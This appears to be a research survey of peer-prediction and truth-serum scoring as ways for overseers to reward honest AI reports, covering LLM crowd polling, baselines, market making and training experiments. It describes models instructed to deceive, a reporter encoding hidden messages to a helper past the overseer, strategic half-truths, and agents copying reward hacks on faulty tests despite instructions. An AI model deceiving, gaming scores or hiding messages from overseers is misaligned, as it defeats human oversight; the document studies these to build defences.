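The rule helps most when a minority knows the answer and also knows that most people don't. Anyone who has learned that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania can guess that others will say Philadelphia. The rule helps less in predicting next Sunday's game, because nobody knows the winner and an expert has at best a better estimate of the odds. Lee and colleagues conclude that the key question is how often such informed minorities exist.

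Without one, the rule can overturn a correct majority for no good reason. Before a game between the Cleveland Browns and the Pittsburgh Steelers, Lee and colleagues' participants predicted on average that 20% of the group would pick the Browns. The actual figure was 22%, so the rule picked the Browns, but the Steelers won.

A false belief can also be surprisingly popular because its opponents underestimate how many people hold it. Suppose 10% of a group believe a conspiracy theory and expect 40% of the others to agree, while everyone else expects 3% to believe it. The average prediction is 6.7%, which is below the actual 10%, so the method selects the conspiracy theory. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that everyone knows how common the belief would be if it were false. An overseer who sees only the votes and predictions cannot check that assumption.

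### An early test inside a single model

Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, tried a version for one language model and no crowd. The score of an answer is

P(answer | question) / P(answer | "?"),

the probability that the model gives to the answer after the question, divided by the probability it gives to the same words after a bare question mark. The division serves the same purpose as the public tally in the Peer Truth Serum, which makes a match on a common answer worth less. Asked which Dutch city houses the government, for example, a model might favour Amsterdam because the name is so common in its training text. Dividing by the baseline helps The Hague.

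Goel used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about which people often hold false beliefs, to test models trained only to predict text. The models chose from a list of answers using different rules.

| Model | Most probable answer | Most probable, adjusted for length | Surprisingly likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 36% correct | 36% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 34% | 54% | 58% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 43% | 55% | 59% |
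| LLaMA-2 70B | 37% | 51% | 58% |

The largest gain, 24 points for LLaMA-2 7B, shrinks to four points when compared with the version adjusted for length. A long answer has a low total probability because it has more words. Much of the improvement therefore came from no longer favouring short answers. GPT-2 XL, however, gained 16 points over both alternatives.

The score also lowered accuracy on some kinds of question. With LLaMA-2 7B, accuracy rose from 4% to 74% on questions about confused identities but fell from 75% to 8% on questions about misinformation. The accepted answer to the misinformation questions is often "I have no comment", which suits almost any question, so seeing a particular question makes it little more likely. Accuracy also fell from 86% to 29% on tautologies, such as whether all real numbers are real numbers, because the expected answer was true and the score favoured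 unexpected, false ones. The score mostly helped or made no difference on two tests of everyday reasoning. These models are now several generations old, and Goel did not train any model to produce surprisingly likely answers.

### Polling language models

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested the original rule with language models as the crowd. They sampled each of five open models, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, 25 times per question at each of two randomness settings. The models answered yes or no, predicted what percentage of language models would answer yes, and stated their confidence. The main comparison covers four sets of questions, although the abstract mentions five benchmarks. The table gives the results for one of the larger models, gpt-oss-120B.

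| Questions | One sample | Majority of samples | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7% | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| 100 factual questions (BoolQ) | 80.1% | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| 100 everyday scenarios (Com2Sense) | 65.0% | 41.2% | 45.8% |
| 100 forecasts of events after the model's training | 49.3% | 45.4% | 50.4% |

Neither this rule nor the four others tested consistently beat a single sample, despite using up to 25 times as much compute. Pooling all five models did not produce a consistent winner either. Every method did about as well as a coin toss on the forecasts. The experiment had so few questions that it could easily have missed a gain of a few points, since the 82.0% on factual questions has a confidence interval from 75% to 89%.

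The drop in accuracy on the everyday scenarios is strange. Single samples scored 65% and the majority vote scored 41%. This is possible only if, on the questions the vote got wrong, an average of at least 40% of the samples were right. But changing the randomness setting changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases, which suggests that close splits were rare.

On the expert questions, which came from Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that surprise pointed away from the truth on these questions and in no consistent direction on the others. But the exam's creators had rejected questions that leading models could answer. For yes-or-no questions, this selects for cases where models favour the wrong answer, so reversing the majority answer would have worked too. The 80% figure is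 therefore weak evidence about surprise in particular.

The models' predictions of the vote closely followed the actual vote, but their stated confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right. The surprisingly popular rule relies on people underestimating support for the correct answer, so accurate predictions don't help it. If every model predicted the vote exactly, no answer would be more popular than predicted. Skill at predicting peers also doesn't show that a model knows something they don't.

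A paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, describes the same experiment and conclusion in its lay summary. It is probably the same study under a new title, so it should not count as independent support.

*Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* by Shuo Liu, also at ICML 2026, reports a separate test with more questions, in which four language models judged 871 code-review items. Choosing answers by several versions of the Bayesian Truth Serum score, or by the surprisingly popular rule, was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. This difference of roughly nine items was statistically significant for every version. A smaller test on 150 general questions showed the same pattern.

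The truth serum scores did improve the estimates of how likely each chosen answer was to be right, reducing the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy by 21% to 32% compared with majority voting. Shuo Liu explains that the scores pull extreme confidence towards the middle, which corrects overconfidence but sometimes changes a correct answer. An overseer might therefore use the scores to decide which answers need checking, as Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest for predicted agreement.

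### Shared training and shared mistakes

The theorem assumes that each respondent has her own evidence. Suppose instead that everyone answering the Philadelphia question has unknowingly relied on the same source. When Philadelphia is not the capital, a clue points to "yes" 67% of the time, so there is a 67% chance that the source misleads the whole group. If it does, everyone votes "yes" but predicts that only 86% of the group will. "Yes" is then more popular than predicted, so it wins. A large group with independent evidence would always get this question right, but adding more respondents who read the same source would not help.

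Language models are closer to the shared-source case than human crowds are, because developers train them on much of the same text and by similar methods. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models got a problem wrong on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. The researchers also showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs agreed well above chance, with correlations as high as 0.35. No answer was correct, so this agreement must have come from shared habits of answering rather than shared knowledge.

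Repeated samples from a single model are an even worse crowd. They all come from the same parameters, so a minority answer comes from random sampling, not from evidence that the other samples lack. The model might contain relevant knowledge that rarely appears in its answers, but an unusual answer is not enough to show this.

Letting models talk to one another does not always help either. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) simulated large populations of models exchanging messages. Populations built from four of the eight models tested became confident in false claims.

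### Where agreement does help

Agreement between different models can still be good evidence on problems with many possible wrong answers. Ning Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different developers each solve a problem once, and compared their most common answer with a majority vote among 12 attempts by one of the four. The four-model vote was right more often, scoring 57% against 37% on 30 problems from the AIME mathematics competition and 73% against 65% on 674 olympiad problems. On graduate science questions it scored 36% against 33%, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking one model to score its own 12 attempts did no better than its majority vote on most benchmarks, and often did worse.

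Ning Liu gives a formula for how often this method must fail without warning. If *M* models answer, the chance that they all give the same wrong answer is

*s*ᴹ × E[(1 − *p*)ᴹ],

where *p* is a model's chance of solving a given problem, E averages over easy and hard problems, and *s* is the chance that a model which errs gives the most tempting wrong answer. Suppose four models are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all four are wrong on 0.8% of problems. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, this rises to 12%. On an open-ended problem where *s* is 30%, they would still agree on a wrong answer only 0.1% of the time. On a yes-or-no question there is only one wrong answer, so *s* is 100% and they would agree on it the full 12% of the time.

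This probably explains much of the conflict between the two sets of results. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues regard yes-or-no questions as the easiest case for polling, but on such questions all the wrong votes go to the same answer. They also credit the success of polling in mathematics to programs that check the answers, but Ning Liu's models succeeded there without a checker. The measured rate of unanimous error was zero on the AIME problems, 0.4% on MATH, 3% on the graduate science questions, and 14% on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge with ten options per question. The last two sets are closer to the questions an overseer cannot check, where agreement is less reliable.

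An overseer with a record of past outcomes can also learn which models make different mistakes. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for probabilities on questions from the Manifold prediction market. On 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training ended, the simple average of their forecasts had a squared error of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. A weighted combination, fitted to 160 earlier questions, reduced the error to 0.241, only slightly better than always answering 50%. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. Models whose errors differed from the others' tended to get larger weights, while individual accuracy had almost no effect on the weights. Fitting the weights required known outcomes, which the surprisingly popular rule was designed to work without.

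## Subtracting what the overseer already knows or believes

Peer prediction rewards anything in a report that helps predict a peer's answer, including information the overseer has already read. Suppose an overseer has a summary of a research paper and asks an AI to review the paper. A predictor assigns a peer's verdict a probability of 0.2 before reading anything, 0.6 after reading the summary, and 0.9 after reading both the summary and the AI's report. If the baseline is 0.2, the report scores ln(0.9/0.2), or 1.50, but 1.10 of that, ln(0.6/0.2), is for information already in the summary. If the baseline is 0.6, the report scores ln(0.9/0.6), or 0.41, which is what it added to the summary.

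If *B* is the baseline, *x* the report and *y* the peer's answer, this conditional score is

ln P(*y* | *x*, *B*) − ln P(*y* | *B*).

Its average is the conditional mutual information I(*X*; *Y* | *B*). Kong and Schoenebeck proved this identity using a peer's answer in place of an outcome.

The incentive comes from the first term, where the predictor is given the baseline alongside the report. Subtracting the second term does not change which report scores highest, as with a crowd's score. The table compares a report that paraphrases the summary with one that omits it and describes a flaw in the paper.

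| Report | P(verdict), report alone | P(verdict), summary and report | Score without the baseline | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases the summary | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Names only the flaw | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.41 |

Without the baseline, training would favour the paraphrase. Subtracting it prevents a report that depends only on the summary from earning a positive reward on average, even if the report contradicts the summary every time. If the predictor has learned this pattern, the contradicting report earns zero. If the predictor treats the report as accurate, the reward is usually negative.

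### Reviews scored against a paper's abstract

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to free text. The peer's answer is a whole review, and the baseline is the abstract of the paper under review. A language model reads the abstract and the first review, then gives a probability for each word or word fragment of the second. Multiplying these gives the probability of the full text. Because two reviews can also resemble each other in style, another model first rewrites both as plain lists of judgements. Lu and colleagues leave out the subtracted term because they care only about incentives.

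The score was tested on 911 human reviews of 300 papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020, when few reviewers could have used a chatbot. Each of 500 comparisons replaced a human review with one by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and measured how far the score fell.

| Author of the replacement | Average fall, no baseline | Average fall, abstract as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.0 (standard error 0.9) | 9.2 (0.6) |
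| GPT-4 | 2.9 (0.9) | 5.4 (0.7) |

The two columns use different scales, so each fall is best judged against its standard error. For GPT-4, the fall was about three standard errors without the baseline and eight with it. Individual scores remained very noisy. The differences roughly followed a bell curve, which implies that the human review scored higher than GPT-4's about 56% of the time without the baseline and 64% with it. Both models are now long out of date, and the test was based on the assumption that the human reviews were better.

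Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, kept the subtracted term because they wanted to measure how informative a review is. They first tested their scores on about 180 student reviews of project proposals, where the rank correlation with an instructor's grades was 0.43 without a baseline and 0.48 with an abstract as the baseline. That difference could be due to chance. Grades that GPT-4o gave the reviews directly had a slightly higher correlation, 0.54.

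The direct grader was much easier to fool. Xu and colleagues altered human reviews of 300 conference papers from 2023 and measured how many standard deviations each score changed.

| Change to the review | GPT-4o as grader | No baseline | Abstract as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Substitute a review written from the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
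| Have GPT-4o reword it | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Pad it with fixed, meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

GPT-4o preferred reviews by a model that had never seen the paper to reviews by people who had. The conditional score penalised the model's reviews three times as heavily as the score without a baseline did, which is the best evidence here that the baseline works. The baseline made little difference to the other changes, which don't involve repeating the abstract.

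The predictor can also be weaker than the models it scores. When Xu and colleagues used the scores to rank language models as reviewers, a predictor with 8 billion parameters gave nearly the same ranking as one with 70 billion (rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.93).

### Crowd workers scored against a language model's labels

A language model's answers can serve as the baseline. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect crowd workers who paste in a chatbot's answers. Two workers who do this agree very often, so ordinary peer prediction may pay them well. Zhang and colleagues have a language model label the same questions, then score workers on the agreement that those labels don't explain.

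Their score adapts correlated agreement by comparing answers only across questions to which the language model gave the same label. Suppose the model has called a set of comments toxic. Two honest workers both agree with it on 60% of these comments, both disagree with it on 20%, and split on the rest. They match 80% of the time on the same comment and 58% on different comments, so they score the difference, 0.22. A worker who copies the model says "toxic" every time, so she matches an honest worker 70% of the time whether the comments are the same or different, and she scores zero. The average score measures conditional mutual information, but instead of the logarithm it uses how far the workers' joint answers depart from what independent answers would produce.

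Zhang and colleagues tested this on 3,459 social media comments and on 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers labelled with people's preferences. They treated the original labels as honest and replaced some workers with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, while others answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. They measured how often a randomly chosen honest worker outscored a randomly chosen cheat. Using GPT-4's labels as the baseline raised this figure from 0.70 to 0.85 for the preferences, but by only 0.01 or 0.02 for three kinds of label on the comments. In the worst tenth of simulated crowds for the preferences, the figure was at most 0.77 with the baseline and at most 0.43 without it, which is worse than guessing.

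Adjusting for a separate set of GPT-4 answers helped most with the preferences, because without it GPT-4's choices predicted a human expert's choices better than another expert's did. After the adjustment, the other expert's choices were the better predictor.

The full guarantee against cheating requires the baseline to explain all the agreement between one cheat's labels and another's, and between a cheat's labels and the truth, but in the data it generally did not. Even when the cheats and the overseer used the same model, separate samples from that model agreed in ways the baseline did not explain, and this leftover agreement was often larger when they used different models. A weaker condition, that honest workers have more leftover agreement than cheats, generally held when everyone used the same model. But it covers only workers who copy or guess on some questions and answer the rest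 honestly. It does not cover a worker who combines her own judgment with the model's label, for example by answering "toxic" if either one is "toxic". Zhang and colleagues prove that if the cheats' labels share anything the baseline misses, combining labels in this way can sometimes pay more than honesty.

### Choosing a baseline

A weak baseline rewards information the overseer could have found easily. Xu and colleagues had language models review the 2023 conference papers and compared their scores with those of human reviewers. With no baseline, or with only the abstract, several large models beat the human average. When the baseline also included the strengths and weaknesses stated in the papers themselves, the human reviewers came first. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models were good at finding and repeating these statements, which people didn't bother to do. The models are from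 2024, so this ranking is no longer current, but it shows that the choice of baseline can change whether models or people score higher.

A strong baseline leaves less to reward. If it already gives a peer's verdict a 95% chance, a report can add at most 0.05 when that verdict arrives, and errors in the predictor's probabilities could easily exceed that. A strong baseline also can't fix a bad proxy. In the tampered camera case, a baseline that includes the footage stops rewarding models for saying "diamond", but the score still doesn't reward them for reporting the theft. Xu and colleagues describe a similar limit, in which their score might rank GPT-4o first if every peer review came from GPT-4o.

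The overseer must also decide whether to update the baseline as reports come in. If ten reports describe the same flaw and the baseline stays fixed, each earns 0.41. If the overseer adds each report to the baseline before scoring the next, the first earns 0.41 and the others earn zero, as in Hanson's market. Updating stops a model from collecting the same reward repeatedly, but it makes the reward depend on the order in which reports arrive. GRPO compares several answers to one prompt, so if the overseer updated the baseline after each answer, training would discourage later copies of a good answer. Updating only between rounds of training avoids this.

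Finally, showing the AI the baseline helps when space is short, because the AI can then skip the summary and write about the flaw. But it can bias the AI's answer towards what is already known, as seems to have happened when Tiwari and colleagues showed models the existing forecast. The conditional score lets an overseer avoid this, since only the predictor has to read the baseline. The AI can answer first without it. Its answer will then repeat some of the baseline, but the repetition neither raises nor lowers the score.

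### Paying for a change of mind

All these scores need a peer. Without one, an overseer could reward the AI for changing the overseer's own belief, using that belief as both baseline and proxy, but the reward would not depend on whether the AI's claim was true. Suppose a report moves the overseer from 50% to 90% confidence in a claim. The AI earns the same reward either way, but once the truth is known, the overseer's log score improves by 0.59 if the claim is true and worsens by 1.61 if it is false.

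The AI can exploit this without lying. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) describes an overseer who gives an event a 10% chance. The AI knows a fact that would raise this to 40%, and further context that would bring it back down to 20%. The table gives the expected improvement in the overseer's log score, first by the overseer's own estimate after reading what the AI revealed, and then by the estimate of someone who knew both the fact and the context.

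| What the AI reveals | Overseer's new belief | Value in the overseer's judgement | Value given everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact alone | 40% | 0.31 | −0.05 |
| The fact and its context | 20% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The overseer reasons perfectly from what the AI reveals and still rewards the half-truth about seven times as much, even though it leaves the overseer worse informed than before. Inspecting the report before rewarding it does not help, because the report omits the context the overseer needs. Someone else has to supply that context, and the overseer has to value the first report after hearing the context.

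### Market making

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposed training two models together to do this. The predictor forecasts what a human overseer will believe at the end of the process. The adversary sees that forecast and writes an argument meant to prove it wrong by changing the overseer's mind. The predictor reads the argument and forecasts again. This repeats until the forecasts stop changing, and the overseer then states a final belief. Training rewards the predictor for forecasting that belief and the adversary for how far each argument moves the forecast. Afterwards, the developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary.

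In the example above, an untrained predictor might move to 40% when given the fact. The adversary can then earn 20 points by supplying the context, which lowers the forecast to 20%. Once the predictor has learned that the context always follows, it forecasts 20% from the start and stays there when given the fact, so the half-truth earns no points. Similarly, a false claim that moves the overseer from 50% to 90% stops earning points if a rebuttal exists that the overseer would accept.

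Hubinger compares the forecast to a price in a prediction market whose traders can influence the event. If the price is stable, nothing the traders could do would move the event's probability away from that price. Likewise, the trained predictor should report what the overseer would believe after hearing every argument that could still change that belief.

The adversary must also be "myopic", meaning that it cares only about the reward for its current argument. The writer Katja Grace had earlier proposed buying the truth from a liar by paying whenever the liar's information changes the buyer's mind. Paul Christiano concluded that this would fail because a liar who plans ahead would release the information in small pieces. For example, evidence that would move the buyer's belief from 50% to 20% in one step earns 30 points. If the liar first releases the part that raises the belief to 90%,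 and then the rest, it earns 40 points and then 70 more. A myopic adversary would instead reveal, in a single step, everything that pushes in one direction. Hubinger suggests having the predictor help people check that both models stay myopic, but this relies on tools for inspecting a model's reasoning. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which applies market making to groups of language models, also favours agents that cannot see earlier information.

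The proposal has drawn several objections, some in the comments below the post. The most basic is that a belief can be stable without being correct. If a false argument has no rebuttal that the overseer can follow, the predictor will learn to report the false conclusion. Hubinger acknowledges this risk, which also applies to debate between two AI systems. One suggested remedy is to let the adversary expose any lies in an earlier argument by questioning a saved copy of the model that wrote it.

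Another objection is that the truth may take too long to explain. Suppose the overseer must learn the sum of a long list of numbers but can add only two at a time. In a debate, two models can argue about which half of the list contains the error, then which quarter, and find it in a few steps. In market making, the adversary would have to show the overseer every addition. Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's answers to smaller problems, such as the sum of each half. The commenter answered that such citations could be circular. An argument that 2 + 5 is 8 might cite the predictor's answer that 8 − 5 is 2, which might in turn depend on its answer that 2 + 5 is 8.

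Another objection is that training might never settle on the truth, because the adversary gets no reward once the predictor is right. The commenter's example is a large set of coins. The overseer can inspect only one coin at a time and assumes that half of the unseen ones show heads. If the adversary always revealed every coin, the predictor would immediately learn to give the true number of heads. If the adversary reveals coins only some of the time, the predictor stays uncertain and the adversary keeps getting rewarded. Hubinger replied that a properly myopic adversary would take the predictor as given and ignore how its own behavior had shaped the predictor. The commenter doubted that ordinary training would produce such an adversary, and both agreed that experiments would be valuable.

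Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend market making beyond yes-or-no questions. Several copies of a model send messages in turn, and the overseer rewards each message for how much it improved the decision, judged after all the messages are in. In the example with the fact and its context, the fact earns −0.05 and the context earns +0.09. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that in equilibrium the first copy sends a message that no later copy could profitably correct, and the others stay silent.

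That message is not always the best one. A useful message may have an easy but misleading rebuttal, and the reply to that rebuttal may be too long or laborious to be worth sending. The first copy then expects to lose the argument, so it never sends the useful message. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to show that the resulting loss can't exceed the effort of defending the truth, but they haven't proved it. Their proofs also assume that the overseer draws exactly the right conclusion from what the messages reveal, so they cover missing context but not bad arguments that people find convincing.

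### Usefulness to another model

An overseer can avoid persuasion by using a reward that doesn't depend on human judgment. The Alignment Research Center awarded prizes to several proposals that train a reporter to be useful to another AI. In the vault example, a helper model would use the reporter's answers for a task such as predicting what the sensors will show next, and the reporter would earn a reward when its answers improved the helper's performance. A human simulator would say that the diamond is safe whether or not a thief had taken it, so its answers would leave out information that the helper needs and that an honest reporter would include.

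Rewarding answers for being varied or hard to predict would not be enough, because a reporter could give random answers that are consistent with the footage. Requiring the answers to be useful as well rules out pure noise.

But a reporter could pass useful information to the helper through a code rather than the plain meaning of its answers. It could use several wordings to say that the diamond is safe, and the helper could learn that each stands for a different hidden fact. The reporter could also choose the answers themselves to fit a code. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no questions that the overseer can't check, and the honest answer to each is "yes" 90% of the time. Honest answers carry about 9 bits of information, while coded answers can carry up to 20. The reward could therefore favour a reporter whose answers are useless to a person over one that tells the truth.

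Simple repairs include removing differences in wording and requiring the reporter's answers to be consistent with one another. Both fail against the Alignment Research Center's harder counterexample, in which the reporter makes up a consistent story that fits the footage and encodes the message in its choice of story. It has many stories to choose from because they can differ in details that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. An overseer can avoid questions about the moon, but the footage also doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the camera. The Center gave prizes to proposals that fail only against this strategy, because it is not clear that a reporter could carry it out efficiently.

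The counterexample depends on the helper learning the code. Lu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both used ordinary language models as predictors. These models did not train alongside the reviewers, and another model reworded the reviews before the predictors received them. With this kind of predictor, a report's reward depends more on the ordinary meaning of its words. That dependence weakens if the overseer trains the predictor on the AI's reports to make its probabilities more accurate.

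## Training language models on peer-prediction scores

Qiu and colleagues presented the most direct test of peer prediction as a reward for language models at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters, using a reward calculated from the probabilities that a second model, the expert, assigned. The expert had only 135 million parameters and could not have judged the answers itself.

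### From a question to a weight update

Several models answer the same question separately, writing out their reasoning. The expert then reads a prompt about two students, Alice and Bob, who stand for the source and the target. The prompt contains three earlier questions with both students' answers, then the new question with Alice's answer. The program feeds in the answer Bob actually gave and records the log probability the expert gives to that whole answer. It repeats this with a prompt that leaves out everything Alice wrote, and Alice's score is the difference between the two results.

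In one illustration, three models answer a multiple-choice question about when the best evidence rule, which requires the original of a document in court, does not apply. Eve, a deceptive model, picks public records and makes up a story about a mind-reading specialist. Ruth picks collateral matters, and Grace correctly picks "all of the above". Reading Eve's answer lowers the log probability of another answer from −309.0 to −325.4, so Eve loses 16.4. The total scores over all targets are −16.7 for Eve, 34.9 for Ruth and 33.8 for Grace.

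The best- and worst-scoring answers, Ruth's and Eve's, then form a training pair. Direct preference optimization adjusts the model's weights to make the better-scoring answer more likely relative to the worse one. This step uses only the ranking of the answers, and subtracting the expert's first predictions doesn't change that ranking. Here the model learns to prefer an incomplete answer to a dishonest one, and training doesn't use the correct answer, which came second by 1.1 points.

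### Undoing training in deception

For the main experiment, Qiu and colleagues had four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answer questions from a set of 37,079 in 85 subject areas, and told one copy to deceive. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. They first trained a Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy from 50.8%, and then tried to restore its accuracy with 120,000 pairs chosen by peer prediction.

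| Deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after peer-prediction training | Share of the drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 steps | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 steps | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 steps | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

This recovered half to three fifths of the drop, although the abstract says "most". Accuracy hardly changed between 3,200 and 6,400 steps of recovery training, so more steps on the same pairs would probably not have closed the gap. Peer prediction did better than the usual alternative, in which a model grades each answer from 1 to 10, even when the grader had 7 billion parameters.

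The model had answered about half the questions correctly before the deceptive training, so it already had the relevant knowledge, and the reward brought out what it had stopped reporting. But three of the four copies that supplied answers were honest, so many of the pairs probably contrasted an honest answer with a deceptive one, and the model could recover by imitating the honest copies. Qiu and colleagues note that the same training had little effect on ordinary models such as the original Llama, which they take as a sign that peer prediction can evaluate such models without training them first. The small effect also means the experiment gives no evidence that the reward draws out knowledge an ordinary model withholds.

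Qiu and colleagues conclude that peer prediction withstands optimization pressure, but this experiment applied little of it. They chose all the pairs before the recovery training began, so the model could not try new answers on the expert and learn which ones raised its score. Training with GRPO, which samples and scores new answers throughout, would be a harder test.

### Why a weaker expert might do better

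In another set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues tested how well the scores distinguish honest copies of a model from copies told to deceive. They varied the expert from 135 million to 7 billion parameters and found that peer prediction worked better as the expert became weaker relative to the models it scored. It still worked when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size. Direct grading did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of the grader.

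Their explanation compares the expert to a juror, the target to a defendant and the source to an informant. A strong juror can work out most of the case without the informant, but a weak juror has to rely on the informant, so honest testimony helps the weak juror more and false testimony does more harm.

For example, suppose a strong expert gives the target's answer a 90% chance before reading the source's. An honest source raises this to 95% and a deceptive one lowers it to 85%, so their scores differ by 0.11. A weak expert might start at 25% and move to 60% after reading an honest source or 10% after reading a deceptive one, a difference of 1.79. The explanation holds only if the weak expert understands the source's answer well enough to use it.

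The results did not change steadily with the size of the expert. When the honest and deceptive models were both Qwen2.5-7B, the honest one scored higher on 80% of questions with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, 77% with 1.5 billion, 44% with 3 billion and 74% with 7 billion. All four experts belonged to the same Qwen family, so an overseer can't choose an expert by size alone. Qiu and colleagues suggest testing several candidates on a small set of questions with known answers. The scheme would then need some correct answers for setup, though still none for training.

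### Honest answers and correct answers

An overseer also wants to know whether an answer is correct, not just whether the model is trying to deceive. Qiu and colleagues measured how closely the scores tracked correctness for four models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of expert or grader | Correlation with correctness, peer prediction | Correlation with correctness, direct grading |
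|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the two largest experts, correct answers tended to score slightly lower than incorrect ones. An overseer who can run a 7-billion-parameter model would do better to ask it to grade the answers. Qiu and colleagues point out that the correlation between a continuous score and a yes-or-no outcome is low even when the score perfectly separates the two outcomes, but this explains only a small part of the result. If half the answers were correct and a normally distributed score separated them perfectly, the correlation would be 0.80. It also doesn't explain why the correlations for the two largest experts were negative.

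The correlation is higher, at 0.50, when Qiu and colleagues compare a model's average score in a subject with its average accuracy there. But it varies widely between fields. It was 0.82 in biology, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The theory requires models to start from similar beliefs, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that their beliefs may be more similar in scientific subjects. The scores are most reliable in fields such as mathematics, where overseers often have other ways to check an answer. A correlation between subject averages also doesn't show that the scores can identify the correct answer to a single question, which training requires.

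### Is it only similarity to the majority?

When three of four models are honest, a score that only measured similarity to the majority would also favour honesty. To test whether this explained their results, Qiu and colleagues used models from three families, Mistral, Llama and Gemma, each with an honest and a deceptive version, so that neither side had a majority. The scores still became better at identifying honest models as the expert became weaker. Qiu and colleagues found the same pattern with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without being instructed to deceive.

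These controls rule out similarity to a majority, but not similarity altogether. Honest models tend to converge on the one correct answer, while deceptive models can each make up a different falsehood. Honest answers could therefore resemble one another more than deceptive ones do, even with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. Models that share a misconception would give similar false answers, and instructing models to deceive doesn't test that case.

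Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of deceivers among four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. If an answer gained a point for each peer on its own side and lost a point for each on the other, a single deceiver would score −3 and the honest copies +1. With two deceivers, everyone would score −1, and with three, the deceivers would score +1 and the honest copy −3. In the actual experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral expert, deceivers scored higher than honest copies when they made up half of the group, where this simple count predicts a tie.

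With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copies still scored higher than the deceptive ones when there were two of each. When three of the four were deceptive, which group scored higher depended on the measure, but a copy that switched from deception to honesty while the others stayed the same generally raised its score. A weak expert's scores may therefore depend on more than the number of models on each side, though the evidence comes from a single model family and from lies the models were instructed to tell.

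### What the two theorems leave out

The first theorem extends Schoenebeck and Yu's result from three respondents to any number. With a common prior, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model or expert a higher expected reward. The second theorem does not assume a common prior, but it can require hundreds of participants and as many experts. The recovery experiment used only four participants and one expert.

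Neither theorem covers collusion or establishes that training will reach the honest equilibrium. Both assume that the experts report correct probabilities given their beliefs. The scheme includes a reward to encourage experts to do so, but Qiu and colleagues didn't use it and left the 135-million-parameter expert unchanged. The practical case for such an expert therefore depends on the experiments.

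The proofs also require each model to base its report only on its own private answer. The models in the experiments answered separately, but agents that work together often read one another's work.

### Agents that copy one another's cheats

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when agents can see one another's work. In 17 preregistered experiments, 20,111 agents received programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

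In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one cheated. Agents in one experiment wrote their own code when they cheated, so an overseer looking for copied text would have missed the connection.

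Cheating also spread when nobody labelled any code as accepted. In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An expert that learned of one agent's cheating could therefore better predict what that agent's neighbours would do. Peer prediction rewards this kind of connection, even though it has nothing to do with whether the code is correct.

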